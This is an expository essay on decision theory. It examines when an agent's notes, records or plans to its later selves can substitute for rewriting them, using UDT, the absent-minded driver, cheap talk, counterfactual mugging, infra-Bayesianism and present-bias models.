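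To get the same kind of trust for updateless choices, Demski and colleagues would need a version of UDT that works with a logical inductor's beliefs. Those beliefs can be almost arbitrary at first, which makes them a poor basis for a lifelong policy. The inductor also lacks some of the probabilities UDT needs. A UDT agent has to consider every observation it might make and how likely each one is. When an agent learns by calculating, its beliefs change without any new observation from outside, so its complete state of belief has to serve as the observation. But at any given time, a logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many statements. A statement listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any of the statements they apply to, so the inductor has no probability for it.

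Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification called Bayesian logical induction, which adds constraints on these very long statements so that the agent can treat each revision of its beliefs as an observation. The agent would still need sensible beliefs about what would happen if it responded in a given way to a given state of belief. Demski and Martín Soto have worked out conditions that allow one version of UDT, but Demski and colleagues say this version isn't very good, and it didn't lead to a tiling theorem. They conjecture that some further conditions would be enough to adapt UDT 1.0, but they haven't proved this.

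## When does a message to a later self make rewriting unnecessary?

In the game with the red and green buttons, a UDT 1.0 agent can want to rewrite its later self even though both selves want the same money. Each presses red only because it doubts that the other will press green. A message might be enough to fix this, because the later self needs only a reason to expect the earlier one to press green. Demski writes in his working notes that he had a strong early hunch that some proof using communication should work, but didn't work it out seriously for some time. No published theorem seems to state the remedy in general form, though the reasoning behind it is fairly short.

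### A note beside the buttons

The game that Demski and colleagues describe has no note, so we add one. Before its first press, the agent may leave a slip of paper that says "green" by the buttons. The experimenter then erases the agent's memory of pressing, as before, but leaves the slip. Two greens still pay 10 dollars, two reds pay 5, and a mixed pair pays nothing.

Suppose the later self finds the slip and thinks the first press was green with probability r. As before, green is the better choice if r is above 1/3. Without the slip, the agent put this probability at 20% and pressed red. A rise to 40% is enough to change its choice, even though the agent still doubts that the first press was green, because green is then worth 4 dollars and red is worth 3.

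The first self can now be much more confident than the later one. If it knows that the slip will raise r above 1/3 and that its later self follows UDT 1.0, it can work out that the later self will press green for certain. Its options are:

| First choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Press red and leave no slip | $4 |
| Press green and leave the slip | $10 |
| Press green and rewrite the later self | $10 |

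The slip and the rewrite are worth the same, so the agent has no incentive to self-modify. An unreliable slip restores some of that incentive. If there is a 5% chance that the slip blows away and the later self presses red, the slip is worth $9.50, and the agent would pay up to 50 cents for a rewrite that never fails.

A UDT agent can respond to the slip without updating on it, just as it could respond to the balls drawn from Dai's urn. Suppose the prior gives a 40% chance that there is a slip and the first press was green, and a 10% chance that there is a slip and the first press was red. Pressing green in response to the slip adds 0.4 × $10 = $4 to the expected payoff, while pressing red adds 0.1 × $5 = $0.50. The cases without a slip contribute the same amount either way. The agent therefore presses green, as it would if it had updated.

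### A record of the first press

The first self could leave the slip and still press red, so the later self has reason to doubt it. A photograph of the first press would remove that doubt. If the photograph shows a green press, the later self gets 10 dollars for pressing green and nothing for pressing red, so it presses green. If it shows a red press, the later self gets 5 dollars for pressing red and nothing for pressing green, so it presses red. The first self can work this out, so it presses green.

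*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) discusses a similar example in which an agent forgets its own first move. One pair of moves is best, but the agent can get stuck on a worse pair because neither self gains by changing only its own move.

They contrast this with perfect recall, where the agent remembers everything it has observed and done. Suppose each self then acts as a separate player with the same payoff, does what is best given its beliefs, and expects later selves to do likewise. By a known result, these selves can reach exactly the outcomes that a single planner would choose. A reliable record can therefore get the agent out of the trap by restoring what it would have forgotten.

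We can compare such a record with a rewrite using the notation of Theorem 3, where m is an action that forces the later response f, and h is its harmless counterpart. If the agent takes h and leaves an honest record of it, the later self can choose whichever response b is best given h:

U(m) = U(h, f) ≤ max U(h, b)

The later self will choose f or something at least as good. So in a two-choice problem, rewriting can't beat an honest record if both selves judge outcomes from the same prior and the later one can find its best response. A record also helps the agent that hadn't worked out which button belonged to the best pair and would have paid 5 dollars to fix its later press. It can press green, leave a record, and expect its later self to match it.

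### A plan from a common earlier self

An earlier self can give the same plan to two later selves that never exist in the same history, although a record of what one of them did can't help the other. Suppose Omega tosses a coin, shows the agent how it landed, and asks it to press a green or red button. Omega also predicts which button the agent would have pressed if the coin had landed the other way. It pays 10 dollars if both choices are green, 5 if both are red, and nothing otherwise. The self that sees heads can't send anything to the self that sees tails, but both remember what the agent knew before the toss, so both can follow a plan it made then.

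The LessWrong post *Agents can get stuck in self-distrusting equilibria* describes UDT 1.0 in similar terms. Its author says that different versions of an agent cooperate by finding a common ancestor they can coordinate around. If the ancestor leaves an explicit plan, each later self has a reason to follow it:

1. Before the possibilities branch, the earlier self compares complete policies and picks the best one, π.
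2. It stores π in its memory, where every later self will find it.
3. A later self considers responding to its observation with some other action. If it expects all the others to follow π, this would amount to following a different complete policy, identical to π except for that one response.
4. The earlier self has already compared that policy with π and found it no better. The later self therefore gains nothing by departing from the plan.

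The earlier self can then expect the full value of π without changing anyone's decision rule. Forcing every later self to follow π through a rewrite would be worth the same, as long as the environment treats agents the same whenever they behave the same. If several policies are equally good, the plan also specifies which one to use.

Piccione and Rubinstein mention a 1957 interpretation by the mathematician John Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose agents act at different times, share the same interests, and follow instructions. In a company like this, head office doesn't need to change how a branch manager thinks if the manager wants the same thing and has a copy of the plan.

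The plan must reach the later selves intact. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, point out that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can modify it. If someone changed "green" to "red" in the tails self's memory of the plan, the two selves could press different buttons and get nothing.

The earlier self also needs enough time and computing power to find the plan, since it has to compare as many policies as a UDT 1.1 agent would. The message is much smaller than the set of policies compared, because with 20 possible observations it only has to list 20 responses. The earlier self can also send part of a plan. If only three of the responses have to fit together, it can compare the eight ways of making those three choices and leave the other 17 to the later selves.

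Even a good plan can fail if the selves doubt one another. Suppose ten selves press a button in turn, and the experimenter erases the agent's memory after each press. The agent gets 10 dollars if all ten press green, 5 if any of them presses white, and nothing otherwise. The plan is for everyone to press green. One self thinks that each of the other nine has an independent 10% chance of pressing red by mistake. Pressing green then has an expected value of 10 × 0.9^9, or about 3.87 dollars, so it presses white for a certain 5. It would follow the plan only if it thought each of the others was at least 92.6% reliable. With only one other self, 90% would be enough.

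### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a man in a bar plans his late-night drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (worth 0), and the second leads home (worth 4). If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel (worth 1). He knows that he is absent-minded. When he reaches an exit, he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

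He therefore has to respond to both exits in the same way. If he always leaves, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. He does better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability c each time, his expected payoff is:

4 × c × (1 − c) + 1 × c² = 4c − 3c²

This is highest when c is 2/3, which gives him 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would give him 1.25.

The absent-minded driver can't get an expected payoff above 4/3 by rewriting himself in the bar. Any rule he adopts there must treat the two exits alike, because they look the same to him. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that he can't use any external device to keep track of where he is. Suppose instead that he has a piece of chalk. He draws a line on the dashboard when he passes an exit, and leaves the highway at the next exit if he sees a line. He then gets home every time, for a payoff of 4.

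The chalk doesn't have to be reliable. If the line survives with probability s, and he continues whenever he doesn't see one, his expected payoff is 4s + (1 − s) = 1 + 3s. This is more than 4/3 when s is greater than 1/9.

A driver who could rewrite himself on the road would have another way to get 4. At an exit, he could continue and turn himself into someone who leaves at the next one. But this works only because the new rule does the chalk's job of recording that he has passed an exit. (The limits on self-modification in Theorem 3 exclude such a rewrite, because it changes the response to the same observation that prompted it.)

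People disagree about whether the driver has any reason to rewrite himself in the bar. Suppose he can't choose at random and plans to continue at both exits. When he reaches one, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, while sticking to his plan is worth 1. He wants to change his mind, even though he knew all along that he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed.

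Piccione and Rubinstein show that choosing at random doesn't remove the conflict. If the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3, he will think an exit he reaches is 60% likely to be the first. Given that belief, he will want to continue with probability 1/3 instead. The only plan he wouldn't want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when he evaluates it in the bar. A driver who expected to settle on that plan would gain about 0.15 by making himself continue with probability 2/3.

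Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ, but there is no paradox or inconsistency. Piccione and Rubinstein also discuss a way of reasoning that avoids the conflict, in which the driver takes his behaviour at the other exit as given and decides only what to do at this one. If his plan is to continue with probability 2/3, leaving and continuing both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so he has no reason to change the plan.

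A UDT driver would also keep to the plan, because he still evaluates it from the bar. He gains nothing by rewriting himself there, but a reliable chalk mark raises his expected payoff from 4/3 to 4 by showing him which exit he has reached. It then no longer matters how he should reason when he can't tell the exits apart.

### Notes that the later self ignores

Game theorists call messages cheap talk if they cost nothing to send and don't commit anyone to anything. Such messages may not make rewriting unnecessary, because the later self may ignore them. Suppose the first self presses red whatever it writes, and the later self presses red whatever it reads. The later self is right to ignore the note, because it is no evidence that the first self pressed green. The first self is right to press red, because its note won't change what the later self presses. In this babbling equilibrium, the agent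 gets 5 dollars, and its first self would pay up to 5 dollars to rewrite the later one.

The post on self-distrusting equilibria makes a similar point about people. Dean thinks of himself as hard-working but stays up late, because he doesn't believe his future selves will work hard even if he goes to bed early for their sake. A person's successive selves can communicate through memory, but the post argues that communication is hard to define or rely on when they don't trust one another. Here the sender has the doubts, so although Dean could leave tomorrow's Dean a note about the early night, he has no reason to go to bed early unless he expects the note to work.

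A little trust may be enough to break the pattern, though 10% is too little in this example. Suppose the later self in the button game is 90% sure that the first self is a babbler who pressed red, and 10% sure that it is sincere and pressed green. If a babbler would write "green" half the time, a note with "green" on it raises the probability that the first self pressed green only to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45), or about 18%. The later self needs at least 1/3 to press green, so it still presses red.

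Now suppose the note reads "I am pressing green, so please press green too", and a babbler would write this only one time in a hundred. The probability rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 92%, and the later self presses green. The note wouldn't work if selves that press red often wrote the same sentence, or if the later self was certain that the note was insincere. The later self would then need something like the photograph to be persuaded.

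A note can also go missing. *Faulty Communication* discusses Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game, in which unreliable messages prevent common knowledge (both sides know something, both know that both know it, and so on). This can make coordinated action impossible.

The selves in the button game don't need common knowledge that the note arrived. Suppose the later self presses green if it finds the note and red if it doesn't. For the first self, leaving the note and pressing green is worth $10 times the probability that the note arrives, while pressing red without leaving a note is worth $5. The first self should leave the note and press green if the note is more than 50% likely to arrive. The first self never finds out whether the note arrived, but the later self can act on it without sending a confirmation.

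### Agreeing on what the note means

Even a note that arrives can be ambiguous. In the version of the game that pays only if the agent presses a different button each time, the first self might press green and write "green" to record what it pressed. If the later self reads the word as an instruction, it presses green too and they get nothing. The two selves have to agree on how to read the note, which is itself a coordination problem.

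Interpreting a note is usually easier than coordinating without one. The experimenter erases the agent's memory of one press but not its knowledge of English, so both selves share the same language and habits. The first self can also write a longer note, such as "I pressed green, so press red". Once the agent has a convention for reading its own notes, it can use it in many different games. A self that has lost the convention as well as the memory would be worse off, because a note explaining the convention would be just as hard to read.

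### Aumann's doubt about cheap talk

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a different objection in 1990. He conjectured that cheap talk doesn't necessarily help people coordinate, even on an outcome that is better for both of them. The following payoffs show why. Each number is what you get, and the other player faces the same choice:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player plays safe |
|---|---|---|
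| You cooperate | 9 | 0 |
| You play safe | 8 | 7 |

Both players do best if both cooperate. But even if you intend to play safe, you would like the other player to cooperate, because you would get 8 instead of 7. You therefore have a reason to announce that you will cooperate whatever you intend to do, so the other player has no reason to believe you.

This objection doesn't apply when both selves receive the same payoff. A self that is about to press red gets 5 dollars if its later self also presses red and nothing if the later self presses green, so it would only hurt itself by writing "green". Whatever the first self does, the response that is best for the later self is also best for the first. The first self therefore can't gain by misleading a later self that would respond correctly to the truth. In Aumann's kind of game, a player can gain by misleading a partner, because a player who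 plays safe gets 8 if the partner cooperates, while the partner gets 0.

Whether the sender acts before or after sending the message can matter when the payoffs differ. In an experiment from 2000, the economist Gary Charness found that messages helped people coordinate if they sent them before acting, but not after. *Timing of messages and the Aumann conjecture* (2013) offers an explanation that divides the sender into a signalling self and an acting self, and shows that fully informative communication is possible in equilibrium only if the message comes first.

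With the payoffs above, if the signalling self announces cooperation and the other player believes it, the acting self prefers 9 to 8, so it cooperates and the announcement turns out to be true. But if the acting self has already moved, the signalling self wants the other player to cooperate whatever the move was, because 9 is better than 0 and 8 is better than 7. It sends the same message in either case, so the message contains no information. In the button game, the message works whether it is sent before or after the action, since even a self that has already pressed a button wants its later self to know which one it was.

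### Copies that cannot talk

Messages come too late in an example that Wei Dai used in 2010 to show that UDT 1.0 needed repair. Omega tells the agent that it has just been copied and that the copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and chooses option A or B. If they choose differently without talking to each other, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing.

If copy 1 thinks that the other copy will make the same choice, A and B both look worthless. If it thinks that the other copy will make the opposite choice, A and B look equally good. Copy 1 may as well choose A, but copy 2 can reason in the same way, and then they both get nothing. UDT 1.1 solves this problem the same way it solved the game that paid for pressing different buttons. Both copies settle on the same winning policy, and each makes the choice that the policy assigns to its number.

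A single message from copy 1 would also solve the problem, but the rules forbid it. The copies can't rewrite each other either, so any remedy has to come from the self that existed before the copying. That self didn't know about this game, but it could have stored a general instruction in its memory. For example, it could have told its later selves to work out the best complete policy whenever they had to coordinate, and to take the first alphabetically if several were equally good.

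The two successful policies are AB, in which copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, and BA, in which they do the reverse. The instruction is to follow AB. A copy that expects the other to follow the instruction does best by following it too, even though it still decides by UDT 1.0. The earlier self could have got the same result by rewriting itself as a UDT 1.1 agent with a fixed tie-breaking rule.

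## When does a message to a later self change nothing?

The note beside the buttons worked because the later self didn't know which button the first self had pressed. In counterfactual mugging, the later self isn't missing a fact like that. Suppose the agent learns of Omega's game before the toss and, instead of rewriting its later self to pay, leaves it a note: "If the coin lands heads, pay the 10 dollars, because a policy of paying is worth 45."

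If the coin lands heads, the later self learns nothing new from the note, because it already knew the rules of the game and could have worked out the expected gain of 45 dollars itself. A CDT or EDT agent that knows the coin landed heads still sees paying as a loss of 10 dollars, so it refuses. Omega can predict this refusal, so the agent can expect to gain nothing from the game with the note, while the rewrite would have been worth 45 dollars.

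A more eloquent note wouldn't work any better. Readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* tried several arguments for persuading the self that has lost the toss to pay. One asked it to imagine that the coin had landed the other way, and that Omega was explaining that it got no prize because it would have refused to pay. It would then wish it were the sort of agent that pays, and an agent that wants to be that sort should pay when asked. Another reader replied that the coin has already landed and Omega won't play again, so paying can't make the prize any likelier. These two readers agree about every fact of the game, so neither could change the other's mind by stating one.

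A note can change the later self's choice if it tells that self what paying will cause. The wiki page *Counterfactual Mugging* mentions Yudkowsky's view that an agent should pay if the problem recurs, because paying improves its chances in the next round. Suppose the note says that Omega will toss the coin again tomorrow and will base its forecast on what the agent does today. Paying then costs 10 dollars now and brings a 50% chance of 100 dollars tomorrow. Even a CDT agent pays, since it expects to gain 40 dollars overall. In the original game, which Omega plays only once, this note would be false.

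### A note in front of Newcomb's boxes

A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem could leave itself a note to take only the opaque box. The note might affect how likely the later self thinks it is that the million is there, but taking both boxes is worth 1,000 dollars more whatever that probability is. So the later self can agree with the note that agents who take one box end up richer, and still take both. This verdict doesn't come from an odd way of applying CDT to an agent that first writes a note and then chooses. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) extended both theories to agents that alternate between acting and observing, and found only one natural extension of CDT. (They found two for EDT. But an EDT agent needs no note in the standard problem, and if the boxes are transparent, it can see the million and a note won't make it forget.)

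As with Omega, the note would have to change what the later self thinks its choice will cause. Suppose the later self comes to believe that the predictor may not have filled the opaque box yet, and will fill it based on what the agent is about to do, with the usual 99% accuracy. Taking one box gains $979,000 on average if this is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. A CDT agent would therefore take one box even if it gave this possibility a probability of only about one in a thousand.

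Suppose an earlier self leaves its later self a note containing a story it knows is false. The later self knows that the earlier self would want it to believe the story whether or not it was true, so finding the story in the note is no evidence that it is true.

### What the later self would have to count

The self that sees heads would pay if it still gave some weight to the tails case. To do this, it needs two numbers from before the toss: the probability of ending up in its present situation, and the utility the agent could expect from all the situations it might have ended up in instead. It could then score each act like this:

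score = P(reaching this situation) × value from here on + utility expected elsewhere

The last term already allows for how probable the other situations were. In counterfactual mugging, it is half of the 100-dollar prize if the agent pays, and nothing if it refuses:

Pay: 0.5 × (−10) + 50 = 45

Refuse: 0.5 × 0 + 0 = 0

Infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on learning agents, has an update rule that keeps both numbers. The framework is for agents that can't describe their environment exactly, often because the environment is more complicated than they are. Such an agent considers a set of possible environments without assigning them probabilities, and judges each policy by how well it would do in the worst one.

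In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa use a small example to show why the agent should keep the numbers. The agent sees how a fair coin lands, then calls "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in, Copy or Reverse Heads. In Copy, it scores 1 if it names the side it saw and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it scores 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it calls, but if the coin lands heads, it scores 1 for calling "tails" and 0 for calling "heads".

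If the coin lands tails, the agent should call "tails", which helps in Copy and does no harm in Reverse Heads. Now suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent forgets about the tails case, its two calls look equally good, because either could score 0. But before the toss, the agent could already count on the tails case for 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in Copy and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Once it includes these numbers, the calls are no longer equal:

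| Call after seeing heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent calls "tails", as it would have planned. Diffractor and Vanessa picture the earlier self yelling from the sidelines at a later self that is about to treat the two calls as equal. The yelling helps only if the later self can use the numbers. If it follows the infra-Bayesian rule but has forgotten the 0.5 and the 0.25, a note giving those figures will determine its call. If it updates in the ordinary way, it can believe the same note, but its calculation will use neither figure.

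The same contrast appears in a variant of counterfactual mugging that one of Nesov's readers proposed. A being called No-mega asks for nothing and gives a prize to any agent that would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the prize is 100 dollars and the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth 45 × (1 − p) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 100 × p dollars, so paying is better if p is below 9/29, or about 31%.

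Now Omega asks for its 10 dollars, and the agent has forgotten what p was. If the agent scores acts by the formula above, it will pay if it reads in a note that p was 10%, and refuse if it reads that p was 40%. A self that has updated on meeting Omega and seeing heads refuses whatever p was.

### How the forecast enters the formula

The calculation that gave 45 dollars assumed that the utility expected elsewhere is 50 if the agent pays and 0 if it refuses, as though an act on heads could change what happens on tails. But environments in the infra-Bayesian framework respond only to what the agent actually does, so the rule needs some other way to make Omega's forecast depend on the agent's policy.

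Diffractor and Vanessa call their solution the Nirvana trick. For each policy the agent could have, they include an environment in which the predictor has already forecast that policy. If the agent ever contradicts the forecast, it receives an enormous or even infinite reward, which they call Nirvana. Counterfactual mugging then has two environments:

| Act after seeing heads | Omega forecast payment | Omega forecast refusal | Worst case |
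|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × (−10) + 50 = 45 | Nirvana | 45 |
| Refuse | Nirvana | 0.5 × 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |

The agent never expects to reach Nirvana, because it judges each act by the worst environment. It therefore disregards the environments where it would prove Omega wrong, leaving only those where Omega is right. The forecast now depends on the policy, even though each environment responds only to the agent's acts. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* builds the general theory around functions that take a whole policy and return the set of outcomes it might lead to, together with the utility expected elsewhere.

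The trick doesn't work for every predictor. Suppose Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and a predictor that never makes mistakes puts in the million only if it forecasts that the agent would take one box on seeing it. In one of the environments, the predictor has forecast that the agent would take both. The agent therefore sees an empty box, takes the other box and gets 1,000 dollars. Even if the agent would have left the 1,000 behind on seeing the million, it never sees the million, so it can't contradict the forecast. In the worst case, then, the agent gets 1,000 dollars whether or not it would have taken one box, so the rule gives it no reason to be an agent that would.

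If the predictor sometimes fills the box by accident, the agent does get that chance, and the problem disappears. The series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes a condition called pseudocausality that connects the best policy under the framework to the best policy in the original problem. It requires, roughly, that what the agent would do in a situation matters only if that situation has some chance of arising. Counterfactual mugging meets the condition because the coin lands heads half the time whatever Omega predicts. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* analyzes counterfactual mugging and several versions of Newcomb's problem for agents that face the same problem repeatedly.

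None of this gives an ordinary updating agent a reason to adopt the rule. One reader of Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction asked why the earlier self, which cares what the agent calls after heads, is right and the later self, which is indifferent, is wrong. Someone conceded in reply that one could ask the same about ordinary probabilities, since nothing forces today's beliefs to follow from yesterday's by Bayes' rule, but added that it is still interesting to ask what happens if the earlier self can enforce its opinions.

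But choosing how a successor updates is a way of binding it, and an earlier self that can do this has good reason to choose the infra-Bayesian rule, or simply UDT. If it can only send the two numbers, the message has no effect unless the successor already uses them.

### A later self that cares less about the future

A message can also fail when nobody is predicting anything. An agent is present-biased if it gives more weight to what happens now than to anything later. Suppose the effort of doing a task lowers the agent's utility by 6 that day, and the task brings a benefit of 10 later. The agent counts every future payoff at half its value, however far away it is.

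A day ahead, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so the agent halves both. On the day, it halves only the benefit:

A day ahead: 0.5 × (10 − 6) = +2

On the day: 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1

The earlier self wants the later one to do the task, and the later one doesn't want to. Both know that the task takes 6 units of effort and brings 10 units of benefit. If the earlier self leaves a note explaining that the task is worthwhile, the later self learns nothing new, because it already knew this when it made the plan. It would change its mind only if the note convinced it that the benefit was more than 12 units.

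A fine of slightly more than 1, payable on the day if the agent skips the task, would be enough. The earlier self would also pay up to 2 to rewrite its successor. *Intentional time inconsistency* includes an everyday example, in which a man promises himself every morning that he will go to bed early but stays up late every night. After enough broken promises, he may try something firmer, such as telling his spouse that he feels tired and ought to have an early night. This gives his evening self no new information, but it may make staying up more awkward.

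The present-biased agent still counts every outcome, unlike an updating agent in counterfactual mugging. Telling it the probability of reaching this situation, or what it could expect in other situations, wouldn't help, because its choice in this example can't affect any other situation.

### Forgetting, and choosing not to find out

The earlier self has more options if the later one doesn't know how large the benefit is. Economists often model a present-biased person as a series of selves playing a game, in which one self can influence the next by controlling what it knows, and may do better by telling it less.

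*A Theory of Self-Prospection* (Borisova and Vellodi, 2024) describes earlier work by Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti on "strategic ignorance", where a present-biased person is better off avoiding free information. The task from the last example shows how this can happen. Suppose the benefit is equally likely to be 10 or 16, and the agent could look up which before the day comes.

If the agent doesn't look, its later self expects an average benefit of 13. Half of that is 6.5, just more than the effort of 6, so it does the task. If the agent does look, its later self does the task only when the benefit is 16:

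| | Does the task when the benefit is | Value to the earlier self |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look | 10 or 16 | 0.5 × (13 − 6) = 3.5 |
| Looks | 16 only | 0.5 × 0.5 × (16 − 6) = 2.5 |

The earlier self would give up 1 to avoid finding out. Without the present bias, it wouldn't mind finding out, since the task is worth doing in both cases and its later self would do it.

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, whose models Borisova and Vellodi also discuss, ask whether a person can gain by selectively forgetting information as well as by avoiding it. Suppose the earlier self receives bad news if the benefit is 10 and no news if it is 16, and that it can erase bad news from its memory and always does. The later self never remembers bad news, but it knows that any bad news would have been erased, so remembering none doesn't persuade it that the benefit is 16.

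Forgetting can still work. If the bad news had a 50% chance of arriving, the later self again expects an average benefit of 13 and does the task. If the chance was 80%, it expects only 11.2 and does nothing, even when there was no bad news and the benefit is 16. The agent would then have done better with a reliable memory, because its later self would have done the task when there was no bad news. In this example, forgetting all bad news helps the earlier self only if the chance of bad news is no more than two in three.

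A message can achieve the same thing if it is vague enough. Suppose the benefit is 2, 10 or 16 with equal probability, and only the earlier self finds out which. Without a message, the later self expects a benefit of about 9.3 and does nothing. A message giving the exact figure isn't credible, because the earlier self wants the task done when the benefit is 10 and would write "16" to get it done.

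But the earlier self could just write "worth doing". It has no reason to write this when the benefit is 2, since it doesn't want the task done either. The later self can therefore conclude that the benefit is 10 or 16, an average of 13, and it does the task. The earlier self gets the same result as it would have got by rewriting its successor. The note works because it doesn't reveal whether the benefit is 10 or 16, which is the detail the two selves would disagree about, so it stops working if the later self can look up the figure.

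Borisova and Vellodi's own model concerns feedback that arrives over time. Someone is learning an instrument, say, and doesn't know whether she has the talent for it. She can keep trying or go back to a safe activity. They compare three ways for her to find out:

| Feedback | What she hears about | What happens to her confidence when she hears nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Only results that show she lacks talent | It rises |
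| Negative | Only results that show she has talent | It falls |
| Transparent | Both | It stays the same |

The names, which look reversed, refer to how her confidence moves while she is still learning. For someone without present bias, the choice of feedback doesn't affect when to give up. Suppose playing is worth 10 an hour to a talented player and 1 to an untalented one, and the safe activity is worth 4. Counting only the value of playing, she should continue if she thinks the probability that she is talented is at least one third. If results arrive at the same rate at which she discounts the future, the chance to learn more lowers this threshold to 20% under all three kinds of feedback.

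Borisova and Vellodi prove that, with present bias, positive feedback always leaves the learner at least as well off as the other two, and strictly better off for some starting levels of confidence. When she is about to quit under negative feedback, she can look forward only to what she might hear in the next moment. Under positive feedback, she can look forward to a long stretch of playing with growing confidence, which does more to outweigh the effort in front of her. Her later selves are as impatient as before. The theorem applies to an idealised learner, and Borisova and Vellodi connect it to findings in psychology without testing it on people.

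### Selves that don't trust one another

The selves considered so far disagree about what to do, or would if they knew the same things. Selves that want the same outcome can also fail to help one another. The 2026 LessWrong post on self-distrusting equilibria gives a formal example of an agent that settles for a mediocre choice because it expects its successors to punish any departure forever.

Here is a version with invented numbers. Each day, the agent picks an option worth 0, 1 or 2. Every self remembers all the earlier picks and wants the largest total, with a discount factor of 0.9 per day. The selves all follow the same rule: pick 1 if every earlier self picked 1, and otherwise pick 0. Today's self knows this, so it compares:

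Pick 1: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10

Pick 2: 2 + 0 + 0 + ... = 2

The agent picks 1, and so does every later self. Each self makes the best choice it can given its beliefs about its successors, and those beliefs are correct. If they had all picked 2, the total would have been 20. The post calls an agent like this locally rational.

Today's self could pick 2 and leave a message asking its successors to do the same. But their rule depends only on past picks, so they would still pick 0 after reading the message. This fits the doubts raised in the post about communication without trust. Rewriting the successors to pick 2 every day would raise the total from 10 to 20, so the agent has a strong incentive to self-modify, even though no self is biased towards the present and no predictor is involved.

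This example depends on successors that would act against their own interests. Suppose yesterday's self did pick 2. Today's self expects all later selves to pick 0 whatever it does, so it would do better to pick 2 too. The post acknowledges that such threats aren't credible. Local rationality requires each self to choose well only in the history that actually happens, while game theorists often use a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires good choices after every possible history.

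Under the stricter standard, the trap disappears, because selves with the same goals, perfect memories and correct beliefs about one another would all pick 2. The example is therefore a warning about agents that would carry out pointless threats against themselves. The post argues that such agents are less strange than they sound, since people sometimes punish others even when it no longer serves any purpose.

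A later self can also distrust an earlier one. *On Defecting On Yourself* describes someone with a crippling fear of eating poisoned food. Testing a meal is a small nuisance that seems worth the trouble at any given meal, but the nuisance adds up over a lifetime. If poisonings are rare, she would rather never test than always test. She would most like to test this meal and then never again. But if she tests today, her future selves have no reason to think that today's self believed the food was safe. The essay concludes that the only stable patterns are testing every meal and testing none.

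A note from yesterday saying that the food is fine doesn't help someone who always tests it, because she doubts yesterday's judgment. The post on self-distrusting equilibria suggests that people often get by without such notes. A recovering alcoholic may stay sober because sobriety has become part of her identity and she expects her later selves to share that identity. The post conjectures, but doesn't prove, that a shared identity of this kind can replace both calculation and communication.

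Richard Ngo, who supervised the work behind the post, has argued that agents can share values without trusting each other, and this could apply to successive selves. Two agents can have the same utility function but different beliefs, and in particular, neither may be certain that the other has the same values. Each would then rather keep resources than hand them over, which brings back problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

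Suppose today's self can do 100 dollars' worth of good with some money now, or leave it to tomorrow's self, who could do 130 dollars' worth. If tomorrow's self has different values, the money is wasted. Leaving it is the better choice only if today's self is more than about 77% sure that tomorrow's self will share its values. Tomorrow's self may share them, but it can't send a message back to say so.

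## Is a later self rationally bound by an earlier self's plan?

A note that says "pay Omega" fails to persuade a self that has seen heads because it gives that self no reason to give up 10 dollars. The note would work on a self that treated the existence of a plan as a reason to carry it out. An earlier self could then announce its plan and would not need locks, contracts or rewrites. Philosophers disagree about whether a plan can give a later self such a reason.

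Ryan Doody's *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* distinguishes synchronic requirements, which concern how things ought to be at one time, from diachronic requirements, which concern how they ought to be across time. A diachronic requirement is irreducible if someone can break it without breaking any synchronic one. Someone who drops a plan because she has started to believe something absurd already breaks a synchronic requirement. The hard case is someone who drops a plan because dropping it is best given her present evidence and aims.

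### A diet and a wired jaw

Adrian Piper gives an example of this in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, while discussing the philosopher Edward McClennen. A woman wants to diet later on but expects to give up when the time comes. She could have her dentist wire her jaw shut instead. Her earlier and later selves value the outcomes differently:

| Outcome | Value to the earlier self | Value to the later self |
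|---|---|---|
| Leaves her jaw alone and diets | 5 | 3 |
| Has her jaw wired | 4 | 1 |
| Leaves her jaw alone and gives up the diet | 1 | 5 |

The earlier self chooses whether to have the jaw wired. If she leaves it alone, the later self chooses whether to diet.

A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the last choice. The later self would get 5 from giving up the diet and 3 from sticking to it, so she would give up. Leaving her jaw alone is then worth only 1 to the earlier self, while wiring it is worth 4, so she has the dentist wire it. This approach goes back to the economists Robert Strotz and Peter Hammond. It treats the later self's behaviour as a fact to plan around, as the present-biased agent did when it arranged to fine itself.

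A resolute chooser, as McClennen and David Gauthier describe one, plans to diet and then diets, even though giving up would be worth more to her at that moment. Her two selves get 5 and 3, while the sophisticated chooser's selves get 4 and 1, so both of the sophisticated chooser's selves would be better off if she were resolute.

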